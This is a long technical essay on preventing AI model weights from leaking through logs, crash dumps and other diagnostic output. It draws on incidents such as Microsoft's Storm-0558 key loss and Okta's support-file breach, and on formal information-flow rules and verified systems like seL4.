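NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the company's confidential virtual machines are meant to prevent a host administrator from reading memory, an attacker from taking unencrypted weights off a disk, and anyone from attaching standard debugging tools to the protected workload. They don't protect against physical attack, side channels, vulnerable inference code, a malicious software image or logging by the application itself.

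NVIDIA's documents conflict on physical attacks. Its introduction to the H100 lists them among the threats that confidential computing helps against, while the threat model excludes them. The introduction also says that the GPU's memory is unencrypted because it sits in the same package as the processor, where NVIDIA considers it safe from everyday physical attack tools. State-backed attackers have better tools, so an owner who worries about them should assume that confidential computing doesn't protect against physical attacks.

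Much of the independent testing excludes side channels as well. Google's review of Intel's TDX 1.5 left out attacks that reveal a protected machine's pattern of memory access. This probably matters less for weights than for prompts. Most models read all their weights for every token, whatever their values, so the pattern reveals little about those values. With a mixture-of-experts model, the pattern would reveal which experts were used, but not their weights.

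Vulnerable inference code is a more practical concern. An attacker who takes control of the serving program through a bug is inside the TEE and can read the weights as the program does. The operator's security team may find the attack harder to notice because it can't read the protected memory. This drawback of confidential computing strengthens the case for a small serving program with few features.

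Model weights can leak through application logs without an attacker, because a TEE doesn't check what the approved program writes to its log. Encryption wouldn't slow such a leak much. NVIDIA measured about 4 GB per second between processor and GPU in confidential mode, so a program could copy one GPU's 62.5 GB share of a model to host memory in about 16 seconds.

Logging is especially awkward when a developer's model runs on another company's machines. In NVIDIA's division of roles, the developer supplies the software image, the customer decides what the service may log and how long to keep it, and the platform operator runs the monitoring. The developer has no access to the operational logs. The container version of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also relies on the platform operator for "logs that exclude sensitive payloads", although that operator isn't trusted with unencrypted weights.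 If weights got into a log, the developer couldn't see them there, and a company that was never supposed to have them would be storing them.

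## Recorded cases of secrets leaving through diagnostic files

There is no known public case of model weights leaving a company through a log, crash dump or other diagnostic file. Companies have leaked smaller secrets this way, including login tokens and passwords. The best-known suspected example is a Microsoft signing key, but nobody has established that it left in a crash dump.

### Microsoft's lost signing key

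When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a short piece of data that the person's browser presents as proof of identity. The service signs its tokens with a secret key. Anyone with that key can make valid tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a Microsoft key from 2016 to break into email accounts. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group accessed mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, describes the group as linked to the Chinese government.

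Two other failures made the key unusually powerful. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but never did. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens let it work for business and government email accounts too.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), published that September, gave this explanation of how the group got the key:

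1. In April 2021, a program that signed tokens crashed inside an isolated production network and left a crash dump.
2. Redaction should have kept the key out of the dump, but a race condition let it through, and Microsoft's systems didn't notice.
3. Somebody moved the dump to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which was connected to the internet. Credential scanning missed the key there too.
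4. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment.

Microsoft called this the most probable route, but it no longer had logs that could show the theft itself.

In March 2024, Microsoft corrected important parts of this account. It had found no dump containing the key. The race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the isolated network, not whether the key could be in it. Microsoft had also said that moving dumps out was consistent with its standard debugging process, but now said only that nothing had prohibited it at the time. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let key material out, and the group had then reached it in a debugging environment through an engineer's account.

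The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had worked through 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. According to the Board, Microsoft had come to consider the crash-dump theory no more probable than the others. Microsoft admitted to the Board in November 2023 that its September explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly for another four months.

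Microsoft's current leading hypothesis doesn't mention a crash dump. A crash dump may have carried the key into a debugging environment, but a log or a copied settings file could also have done so, so the case isn't proof that a crash dump leaked the key.

Microsoft also inferred that Storm-0558 used an engineer's account to get the key. The group broke into Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, using the device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. But Microsoft connects that break-in to the key mainly because it knows of no other break-in by the same group.

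### What holds even if no dump contained the key

Microsoft told the Board that a dump could have included key material and that somebody could have moved such a dump out of the signing environment. So redaction was not reliable enough to justify treating dumps as harmless, whether or not the key got out this way.

The credential scanners were a weak second safeguard. Microsoft said in September 2023 that it had corrected the scanning problem, but six months later it said that its investigations had revealed limitations in credential scanning, which it would address as it discovered them. Model weights are harder for such scanners to detect than a signing key.

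Microsoft's rules also allowed a file to move from a well-guarded network to a weaker one to make debugging easier, which Microsoft now prohibits. The equivalent for an AI developer would be moving a dump containing weights from the protected inference network to a machine where engineers also read email. An attacker who compromised one of those engineers' accounts could then steal the weights.

Microsoft didn't keep its logs long enough to prove its theory or rule it out. If the theft happened in 2021, about two years passed before anyone looked for it. The Board considered it unresolved whether the group had also taken other keys. It regarded losing a key by unknown means as far more serious than losing one by known means, because the company can't tell whether it has fixed the weakness.

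Operators can keep records of who opened or copied a diagnostic file long after deleting the file, because those records are small and contain no tensors. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid for a detailed log of access to its mail and had written its own alerts for unusual activity. Few if any other victims had that log, and Microsoft could not recreate it for them afterwards. A developer that cuts back its logs to protect its weights should therefore keep the ones that record access.

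### Login tokens in Okta's support files

The evidence is stronger for Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, because an intruder demonstrably used secrets from diagnostic files. Okta's support staff routinely ask customers to upload HAR files, recordings of browser traffic that help reproduce a fault (Okta, 2023). These files can contain session tokens, which prove that a browser has already logged in.

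According to *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), an intruder had access to Okta's support system from 28 September to 17 October 2023. The intruder viewed or downloaded files belonging to 134 customers and used tokens from some of those files to take over the sessions of five customers. The intruder got in through an account set up for software rather than for a person. An employee had saved the account's password in a personal Google account, and the password probably leaked from there.

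Okta pointed out that its support system was separate from its production service. But the separation didn't protect the five customers, because the tokens in the support files were valid for the production service.

Okta had logs of the downloads but overlooked them for two weeks because its investigators searched for the event that the system records when someone opens a file from within a support case. The intruder had gone straight to a separate list of files, which produces a different event. One customer, 1Password, reported suspicious activity on 29 September, but Okta found the downloads only after another customer, BeyondTrust, supplied the intruder's network address on 13 October. Bradbury later wrote in *October Customer Support Security Incident* that the intruder had also downloaded a report with names and email addresses.

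An AI developer that sends a crash dump to a hardware vendor for help takes a similar risk. The vendor's support system may be well protected, but the developer can't see who opens the file. Okta could revoke the tokens once it knew which files the intruder had taken, but if the dump contained weights, the vendor would have no comparable way to make them useless to a thief.

### Passwords in internal logs

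Careful companies store only hashes of their users' passwords. In May 2018, Twitter announced that a bug had written passwords to an internal log before they were hashed (Fortune, 2018). Twitter had found the error itself and saw no sign of misuse.

Facebook had the same problem on a larger scale. Canahuati (2019), in *Keeping Passwords Secure*, estimated that the company would notify hundreds of millions of users of Facebook Lite, its app for older phones and slow networks, and tens of millions of other Facebook users.

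According to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024), Facebook had code that masked passwords before they reached its logs, but that code did not run on the Facebook Lite servers. Those servers were supposed to pass data to the main servers, which redacted it before logging anything. After code changes in November and December 2018, the Lite servers wrote some of the data directly to logs.

A Facebook security engineer found a small set of passwords on 7 January 2019 while searching error logs, and a much larger set on 31 January. Most of the passwords in the larger set were inside longer strings of data, and Facebook hadn't known that it was receiving or logging them. To find the rest, the company spent a month searching its systems with an upgraded detection tool and checking the results by hand.

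An inference server could easily have the same gap. Its operator might redact everything that passes through the main log collector, while the GPU driver or a crash handler writes files elsewhere. The redaction code could then pass every test and still miss a file containing model weights.

Facebook found no evidence that anyone had misused the passwords, and nobody outside the company could see them. In a summary of its decision, the Data Protection Commission (2024) still treated their availability to employees as unauthorised disclosure. It imposed fines of €91 million, including €16 million for failing to report and document the breaches. The same standard makes sense for weights. If a log contains weights and people without permission to handle them can read it, the operator has already lost control of the weights, even if nobody has copied them.

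### The Ollama flaw was a bug

In May 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machines. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from Cyera, the security company that discovered the flaw, describes an error in the code that converts model files to a more compact number format. When given a malformed file, Ollama read past the end of the data into whatever came next in the server's memory, which an outsider could then obtain. Ollama requires no login by default, and Cyera estimated that about 300,000 servers were exposed to the internet.

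The Ollama flaw gives a stranger pieces of a server's memory, as a leaked crash dump does. But Ollama's developers never meant the program to read that memory, and they fixed the flaw by checking the data's declared size against its real size. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) lists versions before 0.17.1 as affected. A crash dump, by contrast, is meant to copy memory, so an operator has to decide whether to allow it at all.

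The Ollama flaw is not a recorded case of weight theft either. Cyera and GCVE list prompts, conversations and API keys among the data at risk, but not weights. They may leave out weights partly because people mostly use Ollama to run openly published models, whose weights aren't secret.

### Why there may be no known case with weights

One possible explanation is that such leaks are rare. Nearly every online service handles passwords, but only a few companies have secret weights worth stealing. Common logging tools also expose very little of a large tensor by default.

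However, such leaks would be hard to discover. Facebook found passwords in its logs because an engineer searched for them, and few companies are likely to search their logs for tensors. A company that found weights in an internal log, deleted them and saw no sign of theft would have little reason to announce it. Facebook planned to notify its users but had decided that it didn't have to report the passwords to the regulator. It reported them only after learning that a journalist was about to publish the story.

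The lack of a public case is therefore weak evidence that weights rarely get into diagnostic files. It is somewhat stronger evidence that nobody has taken a leading model through these files and then released it, because a release would be hard to miss.

### How far a key resembles a model's weights

The comparison below uses a common type of signing key and the earlier example of a 1 TB model split evenly across sixteen GPUs.

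| | Signing key | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 2 KB | 1 TB, or 62.5 GB per GPU |
| Dumps needed to get all of it | One | Sixteen, if each covers one GPU |
| Time to send at 1 gigabit per second | Less than a thousandth of a second | About 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Can the owner cancel it after a theft? | Yes | No |
| Where a thief uses it | On the owner's service | On the thief's own machines |

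Before a theft, weights are in most ways easier to protect than signing keys. A size limit could not have stopped Microsoft's key from leaving in a crash dump, because a key does not make a dump larger. One GPU's share of the weights adds 62.5 GB, so a rule that holds back every dump above 1 GB would stop it. A single stray dump is also much less likely to leak a developer's whole model than to leak a company's signing key.

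But a file's size helps defenders only if somebody acts on it, and engineers expect crash dumps to be large. If the rules allow dumps to move to a debugging environment, a 62.5 GB file transfers in about eight minutes and looks like routine work. Once all sixteen shares are there, a thief can copy them out slowly from a network that people watch less closely.

A developer whose weights are stolen is in a worse position than Microsoft was, because it can't invalidate them. Microsoft invalidated its key in late June 2023 and almost immediately saw Storm-0558 trying to get back in by phishing. The group had also used its forged tokens on Microsoft's own mail service, and the traces this left helped Microsoft identify the victims. Someone who runs stolen weights on private hardware leaves no such traces with the developer. The developer's main advantage is that a model loses value as better ones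 appear, whereas the 2016 key still worked seven years later.

The Microsoft case resembles theft of the key that decrypts the stored weights much more closely than theft of the weights themselves. With AES-256, a common cipher, that key is 32 bytes long, so a dump of the program that loads the weights could contain it and look no different from any other dump. The thief would still need the encrypted files, but operators may keep those in ordinary cloud storage. Changing the key after a leak protects only new copies, since the old key still opens any files the thief has already taken. Operators should therefore turn off dumps for every program that handles this key, even if the dumps are too small to hold any useful part of the model.

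## Specifying the inference API as the only authorised output

Facebook's redaction of passwords failed because one group of servers bypassed it. Such fixes cover one path at a time, and somebody has to think of each path first. An information-flow specification precisely states which outputs may depend on which secrets. It applies to every output, including those nobody has considered.

The goal is for the weights to affect nothing that leaves the server except the answers sent through the inference API. This is harder to turn into a precise rule than it sounds, because the most obvious rule forbids diagnostics that every operator needs, and a natural way of relaxing it can permit a full memory dump.

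### Noninterference and declassification

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced a property called noninterference. According to SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence what the other later sees. For a secret, this means that changing it changes nothing an observer can see. A payroll program that prints only the number of employees has this property with respect to salaries, because a pay rise doesn't change the output. The program would lose the property if it also printed the average salary.

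Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification* that noninterference rules out many useful programs, such as one that prints an average salary. Even a password check violates it, because a rejected guess reveals that the password is something else. Such programs need declassification, a deliberate, specified release of information that depends on a secret.

A declassification policy can specify exactly how much information a program may release. Suppose a program may reveal only whether a secret number is odd or even. Then an observer must not be able to tell 4 from 10, but may be able to tell 4 from 7. Plain noninterference would not let the observer tell any two secret numbers apart.

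A policy can specify exactly how much information may be released and still fail. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may reveal at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. If an attacker can choose which digits, a few purchases reveal the whole number. They therefore ask what information a release contains, who controls it, where in the system it happens and when.

Every answer from an inference API depends on the weights, so returning one declassifies some information about them. A specification has to allow this while preventing diagnostic output from revealing anything more.

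### Three candidate rules

Let *w* be the model's weights and *i* be everything else that affects the server, including prompts, settings, random seeds and the order in which parallel calculations finish. *A*(*w*, *i*) is the full set of answers that the API returns, and *D*(*w*, *i*) is all the diagnostic output, including anything the server writes when it crashes. Because *i* includes the random seeds, *w* and *i* together determine both *A* and *D*. Let *w*′ be another possible set of weights for the same architecture.

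- Rule 1 (no dependence): *D*(*w*, *i*) = *D*(*w*′, *i*) for all *w*, *w*′ and *i*.
- Rule 2 (same answers, same diagnostics): for all *w*, *w*′ and *i*, if *A*(*w*, *i*) = *A*(*w*′, *i*), then *D*(*w*, *i*) = *D*(*w*′, *i*).
- Rule 3 (reproducible without the weights): there is an efficient program *S* that produces *D*(*w*, *i*) when given only *i* and *A*(*w*, *i*).

Rule 1 is plain noninterference and the strictest of the three. Any diagnostic that satisfies it also satisfies Rule 3, because *S* can run the server's own code with every weight set to zero and copy the resulting diagnostics. Rule 2 is the loosest. Any diagnostic that satisfies Rule 3 also satisfies Rule 2, because *S* must give the same result whenever it receives the same inputs and answers.

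The rules give different verdicts on four diagnostics that an operator might want:

| Diagnostic output | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each answer | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Hash of the weights | Forbidden | Forbidden until the answers single out the weights | Forbidden without an exception |
| Count of numerical errors | Forbidden | Forbidden until the answers single out the weights | Forbidden without an exception |
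| Full memory dump | Forbidden | Forbidden until the answers single out the weights | Forbidden |

Rule 1 forbids logging even the length of an answer, because the length depends on the weights. If a user asks for the capital of France, one set of weights might produce "Paris" and another a whole sentence. An operator who can't log lengths can't plan capacity or check bills. Rules 2 and 3 both permit logging the length, because anyone with the answer can count its words.

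### How Rule 2 comes to permit a dump

A toy model has one weight, a whole number from 0 to 15. When a user sends it a number, it answers "yes" if the weight is at least that large and "no" otherwise. If the weight is 10 and users send 8, 12, 10 and 11, the answers are yes, no, yes and no. After the first answer, the weight could still be anything from 8 to 15, so under Rule 2 the diagnostics must look the same for all eight possibilities. After the fourth, only 10 fits the answers, so Rule 2 no longer restricts the diagnostics and the server may print the weight.

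In the toy example, this does no harm because anyone could work out the 10 from the answers. But Rule 2 ignores how hard the calculation is, and a large model's answers might be consistent with only one set of weights even though nobody could calculate that set in a reasonable time.

A busy service could reach this point quickly. A 1 TB model contains 8 trillion bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each output token carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so singling out one set of weights takes at least 480 billion tokens. A service that produces 100 billion tokens a day would reach that number in five days. The actual requirement is probably much higher, because most tokens are predictable and carry far fewer bits, but a security rule shouldn't depend on traffic staying below an unknown limit.

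If the architecture allows two neurons to be swapped, along with their connections, without changing any answer, the answers can never identify one exact file. Rule 2 would still forbid a raw dump, but it could permit one that first sorted the neurons into a standard order, which a thief could run just as well.

This symmetry gives engineers an easy test. They can run the server twice on the same inputs, once with some neurons swapped, and compare the answers and diagnostics. If the answers match but the diagnostics differ, the diagnostics depend on something in the weights that the answers don't reveal, which breaks both Rule 2 and Rule 3. A server that passes may still leak in other ways.

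Sabelfeld and Sands found the same flaw in delimited release, an earlier definition with the same form as Rule 2. In their example, a program is allowed to reveal the hash of a password, but it prints the password itself if no other password has the same hash. The program satisfies the definition because any two passwords with the same hash lead to the same output. They propose testing such definitions by checking that a permitted release cannot hide other leaks. Delimited release and Rule 2 both fail this test for the same reason.

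### Rule 3 as a simulation

Rule 3 takes a kind of definition that cryptographers have used for decades and applies it to diagnostic output. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) explains that it is hard to say formally that a person "learns nothing" from an encrypted message, since that person may already know, for example, that the message is in English. Cryptographers compare two people, one who sees the encrypted message and one who doesn't. If the second can work out almost everything that the first can, the first counts as having learned nothing from the encrypted message.

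When several parties compute something together, Lindell's tutorial requires that a program called a simulator can use a party's own input and output to produce a convincing imitation of everything that party sees. In Rule 3, the party is someone who reads the diagnostics, and *S* is the simulator. If *S* can produce the diagnostics without the weights, reading the diagnostics can't help anyone find the weights, because the reader could have run *S* instead.

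Rule 3 therefore blocks the password trick. Even if only one password fits the hash, no efficient program can find a well-chosen password from its hash, so *S* could not print it. For the same reason, Rule 3 forbids dumping a large model, however many answers the service has given.

The specification should define "efficient" with a concrete limit, such as one hour on an ordinary server. Cryptographers define the term by how running time grows with the size of a problem, which is of little use for one model of a fixed size. An engineer who wants to add a diagnostic would have to supply the program *S* that reproduces it. For an answer's length, *S* is a single line of code. Nobody can write such a program for a memory dump, so the request would be rejected without anyone having to prove that the dump is dangerous.

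*Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024) applies this kind of definition to hardware security modules, small devices that hold a secret and use it on request. Noninterference doesn't suit them, because a device that signs documents produces signatures that depend on its secret key. An inference server's answers likewise depend on its weights. The simulator, which Athalye calls an emulator, can query the device's specification but has no access to the secret, and it must reproduce every signal on the device's wires.

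Several of the bugs that Athalye's method catches resemble leaks through diagnostics. In one example, a device guards a backup key with a PIN and allows ten wrong guesses. The specification returns the same error for a wrong PIN as for too many attempts, but a careless programmer might use two error codes. In another, the unused bytes of a fixed-length reply still contain whatever was in memory before. A log record with spare bytes could pick up pieces of an old weight buffer in the same way. Both bugs would make the proof fail, because no emulator could reproduce the output.

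### What Rule 3 depends on

Rule 3 protects the weights only as well as the API does. If an API returns full logits, an efficient program can use them to recover most of the information in the final layer, as Carlini and colleagues did. Rule 3 then allows that information in a log too. This is reasonable for a rule about diagnostics, since the log reveals nothing a customer couldn't already find out. But a new attack on the API would weaken Rule 3 even if nobody changed the server.

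It also matters what counts as an answer. Many models write out hidden reasoning before they reply, and *S* can't reproduce the length of that reasoning unless the API returns the length, for example on the bill. A safety filter may also block an answer that the operator wants to keep as evidence of misuse. The specification could count hidden reasoning and blocked answers as part of *A* even though no user receives them. It must not add activations in the same step, because they can carry much more information than text and enough of them reveal the weights.

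The server also holds secrets other than the weights. *S* receives all the prompts, so Rule 3 permits a log of every conversation, and protecting users requires a separate rule. The key that decrypts the stored weights should be withheld from *S*, as *w* is. The architecture should be withheld too if it is secret. If it is not secret, *S* may use it, and any log may contain tensor shapes.

### Exceptions for hashes and error counts

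An operator may want to log a hash of the weights when a server starts, to confirm that the server has loaded the right version. Rule 3 forbids this because *S* can't compute the hash from the answers. But a 32-byte hash of the complete weight file, like a checksum of a whole tensor, is harmless in practice. At most, it lets someone who already has a copy of the weights check that the copy is genuine.

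The remedy is to list the hash as an exception and give it to *S* along with the answers. The diagnostics must then be reproducible from *i*, *A*(*w*, *i*) and the hash, *h*(*w*). The formal definition of encryption in Lindell's tutorial already allows for such extra information, and Stoughton (2024) likewise shows "leakage" as a separate input to the simulator. The exception doesn't extend to other information about the weights, because *S* can't recover the weights from the hash.

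The exception has to be narrow, because if it allowed a hash of any tensor, an attacker could recover the model from hashes of individual weights.

A count of numerical errors, such as results too large for the number format, is a more useful diagnostic and a harder case. The count depends on calculations inside the model that the answers don't show, so *S* can't reproduce it. An operator still needs it, because a rising count may be the first sign of a faulty GPU. The exception could limit its size. Suppose each of 1,000 servers reports a number from 0 to 15 once a minute. Each report carries at most 4 bits, so the whole service sends

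1,000 × 1,440 × 4 bits = 720 KB a day

and even an intruder who controlled every report would need about 3,800 years to send 1 TB. The count should also cover many requests at once. If the server reported it for each request, someone who could both send prompts and read the counts might search for prompts that just barely cause an error, and so learn about particular weights.

### Encrypted transfers of weights

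Operators sometimes have to move weights off a server, for example to copy a model to another site or save a fine-tuned version to encrypted storage. Even routine loading can involve a transfer, as in NVIDIA's confidential mode, where encrypted weights pass through memory that the host can read. Read literally, all three rules are hard to reconcile with these transfers, because the encrypted data depends on the weights.

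Lindell's account of encryption shows how to adapt Rule 3. The simulator doesn't have the real message, so it encrypts a string of zeros of the same length. If the encryption is sound, nobody without the key can tell the result from an encryption of the real message. Rule 3 should therefore require *S* to produce either the exact diagnostics or an imitation that no efficient program can distinguish from them. The key and the random numbers used for encryption must stay out of *i*, because anyone who had them could tell encrypted zeros from encrypted weights.

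The same exception makes Rule 2 too permissive. Under a fixed key, two different sets of weights never produce the same encrypted file. If that file counts as an authorised output alongside the answers, equal outputs imply equal weights, and Rule 2 permits the server to log the weights unencrypted. This permission would apply from the first transfer, rather than only after billions of answers.

The imitation has the right length only because encryption doesn't hide length. The length of a complete model's file reveals roughly how many parameters the model has, and the length of an update file that lists only the changed weights reveals how many changed. Padding every file to a fixed size hides both numbers.

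A more serious problem is that encrypted weights look equally random whoever holds the key. If an intruder persuades the server to encrypt the weights with the intruder's own key, everyone else still sees noise. The specification must therefore fix who can decrypt the file. The four questions of Sabelfeld and Sands are a good format for writing down such conditions:

| | Hash of the weights | Count of numerical errors | Encrypted transfer |
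|---|---|---|---|
| What | One 32-byte hash of the complete file | A number from 0 to 15, covering many requests | The complete weights, encrypted and padded to a fixed size |
| Who controls it | Nobody at run time; the reviewed code fixes it | Nobody at run time; the reviewed code fixes it | Two authorised people, using recipient keys from a fixed list |
| Where | The program that loads the weights | One counter in the serving program | A separate export program |
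| When | Once at each start | Once a minute | Only during an approved move |

### The argument that the weights stay in

Suppose a developer adopts Rule 3 with these exceptions. The argument that diagnostics then can't give away the weights has five premises:

1. *A*, *D* and the named exceptions include every output of the server.
2. The mathematical model of the server covers failures as well as normal operation.
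3. The code on the server does what the model describes.
4. The hardware carries out the code as the model assumes.
5. In the model, the diagnostics satisfy Rule 3.

Someone who reads the diagnostics can therefore learn nothing about the weights that could not already be computed from the answers and the exceptions.

A mathematical proof can establish premise 5, but whether it applies to a real machine depends on the other premises. The best-documented proof of this kind is for seL4, a small operating-system kernel that keeps programs apart. In their paper *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. They note that attackers have broken many systems with published security proofs, because the proof contained an error, its assumptions were unrealistic or the proven property was weaker than it seemed. Rule 2 is also weaker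 than it seems. Computers now check proofs reliably, so errors in the proof itself are the smallest worry, and most of the remaining doubt concerns the assumptions.

### Whether the list of outputs is complete

No one can be sure of having listed every output. The crash handler, the management controller and a returned hard drive are all easy to forget. Murray and colleagues write that even in seL4, a small system, some of the channels they found surprised people who had worked on it for years. One channel they found existed because seL4 deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so one program could discover whether another still held a reference.

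A developer can make the list much shorter by counting physical exits instead of file types. Athalye's proofs define output as the signals on the device's wires, which covers any new kind of error message because it has to use the same wires. For an inference server, the developer would list the network ports, disks, console and management connection, and treat everything that passes through them as output. Attempting a proof also helps to complete the list. The seL4 proof exposed the deletion channel, which Murray and colleagues closed by restricting how administrators may set up the system.

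This reply works for explicit copies, which have to travel through some exit, but not for side channels such as timing and power use. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the proof of secrecy assumes the hardware model includes every relevant channel, and adds, "We know this not to be the case." Work on timing is ongoing, such as the cache partitioning in Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (2026). Until such work covers inference servers, the conclusion holds only for outputs that the hardware model includes.

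### Whether the model covers failures

When a program crashes, it has often stopped behaving as its designers expected, and other code takes over. A model of the system that describes only successful requests would leave out every crash dump. Formal definitions can have a similar gap. For example, the one Murray and colleagues used for seL4 doesn't cover runs that never finish. This is safe for seL4 because a separate proof shows that its operations always finish, but few inference servers have such a proof.

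Developers can handle much of this by treating faults as inputs. The input *i* then includes events such as "a memory error at step 5,000", and Rule 3 must hold for each of them. *D* includes everything the kernel, GPU driver and crash handler write after the fault.

Some crashes depend on the weights, for instance when an unusually large weight triggers a bug. Such a crash reveals a little about that weight, so the specification needs another exception. It could allow one of 16 fixed error codes per crash, which is at most 4 bits. At about eight failures a day, the rate of Meta's Llama 3 training cluster, this would be at most 4 bytes a day.

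seL4's proofs also don't cover restarting after a crash, because they assume the kernel has already started correctly and leave out about 1,200 lines of boot code. No formal model can describe every fault, since a damaged processor might do almost anything. Protection against faults outside the model has to come from something other than the failed server, such as a separate machine that checks what leaves the server.

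### Whether the code matches the model

Engineers usually write a short, abstract model of a system first and then fill in the details. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* warns that security properties tend to be lost when the details are added. For example, a model may allow the server to attach any digit from 0 to 9 to each log line. A program that picks the digit at random satisfies this model, but so does one that leaks the weights by attaching the next digit of a weight each time.

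Murray and colleagues avoided this by choosing a definition of secrecy that does survive. Under that definition, the model could not leave open any choice whose result a user could see. Removing such choices from seL4's model took about 23 of the 51 person-months spent on the whole secrecy proof. The secrecy proof also relied on an earlier proof that the code does what the model describes, which took about 25 person-years.

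The amount of work this takes is the strongest objection to the whole argument. At 25 person-years for 8,830 lines, a million lines would take about 2,800 person-years, and an inference server with its operating system, Python, PyTorch and GPU driver has more than a million lines. The figures predate AI systems that can write machine-checked proofs, so they overstate the work needed today, though nobody has shown by how much for software of this kind.

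A more practical approach is to verify less code. In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues proved that a signing device with 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of hardware description leaks nothing beyond what a 40-line specification allows. To trust the device, a reader has to check the specification, a description of how a well-behaved computer talks to the device, and the proof tools. After verifying their applications on one processor, the researchers needed two more hours of developer time to move them to another.

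An inference server could benefit in the same way if only a small part of it can write to the outside. A proof about that part would be enough, whatever the rest of the server does with the weights. The method needs some adapting, because servers choose tokens at random and Athalye's definition doesn't allow for randomness. Zhao (2024) extends the definition to devices with random number generators.

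### Whether the hardware obeys

All of these proofs make assumptions about hardware, and some of the usual ones don't hold on a GPU server. seL4's proofs assume that only the processor accesses memory directly, or at least that any other device that does so behaves correctly. GPUs, network cards and disks all access memory directly for speed. The proofs still apply if somebody formally verifies the drivers for these devices, but a GPU driver is so large that this would be hard to do.

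Modern processors can restrict which memory a device may reach, but according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions accounts for this feature. The secrecy proof is complete for only two of the listed versions, one for a 32-bit ARM board and one for a RISC-V board. The version for 64-bit x86 processors, the kind in most data centres, has a proof that the code is correct but none that it keeps secrets.

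Hardware can also contain storage that is missing from the formal model. Murray and colleagues describe a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads or clears. One program could leave data there for another, and the proof might still succeed.

Athalye and colleagues answer part of this objection by including the processor's circuits in the proof. Their processors are simple, and they say fast modern designs such as Intel's and AMD's would need new ideas, so their method can't cover a whole GPU server. It might work for a small device at the server's exit that only has to check and forward short messages. For the GPUs, the developer has to rely on the manufacturer, testing and attestation, which identifies the hardware but doesn't show that it works correctly.

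### Debug builds fall outside seL4's proofs

Programmers often compile a debug build, a version of a program that helps them find faults. According to seL4's *Debugging guide*, a debug build of the kernel adds code for printing messages, a driver for the serial port that carries them, extra internal checks, and error messages when a request fails. These additions create outputs that a proof about the ordinary version doesn't automatically cover.

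seL4's developers exclude them explicitly. None of the verified versions takes debugging or profiling interfaces into account. seL4's list of build options includes a verification setting that turns off the debug build, kernel printing and the logging of performance data. It also blocks an option, meant for profiling, that lets users run their own code with the kernel's full privileges.

The exclusion matters even for small outputs. The kernel has an option to print part of a failed program's stack, the memory where the program keeps its current working values, after certain serious faults. By default it prints 16 words, or 128 bytes on a 64-bit machine, which is a tiny share of a model but enough to hold four 32-byte encryption keys.

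The seL4 project warns that turning on the verification setting does not mean the kernel is verified, since the proofs cover only particular combinations of hardware and options. Two other options, one for ARM processors and one for x86, let ordinary programs read performance counters. Both are off by default, and the documentation warns that they open timing channels, but it doesn't say that the verification setting blocks either option. An operator should compare the complete configuration with a verified one.

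The exclusion is reasonable for a kernel, but it can mislead anyone who relies on the proof. Engineers switch to a debug build when something has gone wrong, which is also when they collect the most diagnostic output. If the server still holds the weights, premise 3 no longer applies to the program it is running. A key service that accepts only the verified build's hash prevents this.

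## Building a server that can emit only approved diagnostics

An information-flow specification has no effect until engineers build it into the server. They can do this when they choose what to install, when they write and check the code, while the server runs, or at the point where data leaves. The easier methods mostly stop accidental leaks, not an intruder who has taken over the serving program.

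### Leaving functions out

If a server's image contains no debugger, remote shell or checkpoint uploader, nobody can use one to copy the weights, even during an urgent outage. This holds only if the server also blocks new code from running, because an intruder could otherwise install the missing tool.

Engineers also have to check every program on the server, including any wrapper that manages the inference engine. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), a study of software for running language models on one's own computer, found prompts in a wrapper's log files days after the requests had finished. When the researchers turned off one of the wrapper's logging settings, they found no more prompts in the files they examined.

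### Types that refuse to be printed

Programming languages let developers define types, which set rules for what code can do with a value. A type for weights could allow multiplication but block conversion to text, so a stray print statement would produce an error or the words "weights hidden", even if the engineer who wrote the statement didn't know that the variable held weights.

A protected type stops protecting the weights once code extracts the raw numbers, which GPU libraries have to do before they can calculate with them. The results of those calculations also need a protected type, or the server can still log activations. Protected types have no effect on core dumps, which copy memory regardless of type.

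Apple's system log does something similar. By default, it omits values that a developer has tagged as private, as Quinn “The Eskimo!” of Apple's developer support explains in *Recording Private Data in the System Log*. But a Mac's owner can make the log show them. The Eclectic Light Company's *Friday Magic* (2026) describes how changing the Mac's security settings and installing a configuration profile makes full web addresses appear in the log. A data type for weights should have no such setting, at least in the production build.

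### Following data through a program

A static check reads source code without running it. It can flag every logging call that might receive a tensor and block the code change until someone reviews it. Unlike a test, it also covers error-handling code that almost never runs. It has trouble with tensors inside larger objects that developers log whole. A checker can treat every object that might contain a tensor as a tensor, but then it raises many false alarms, which engineers learn to dismiss.

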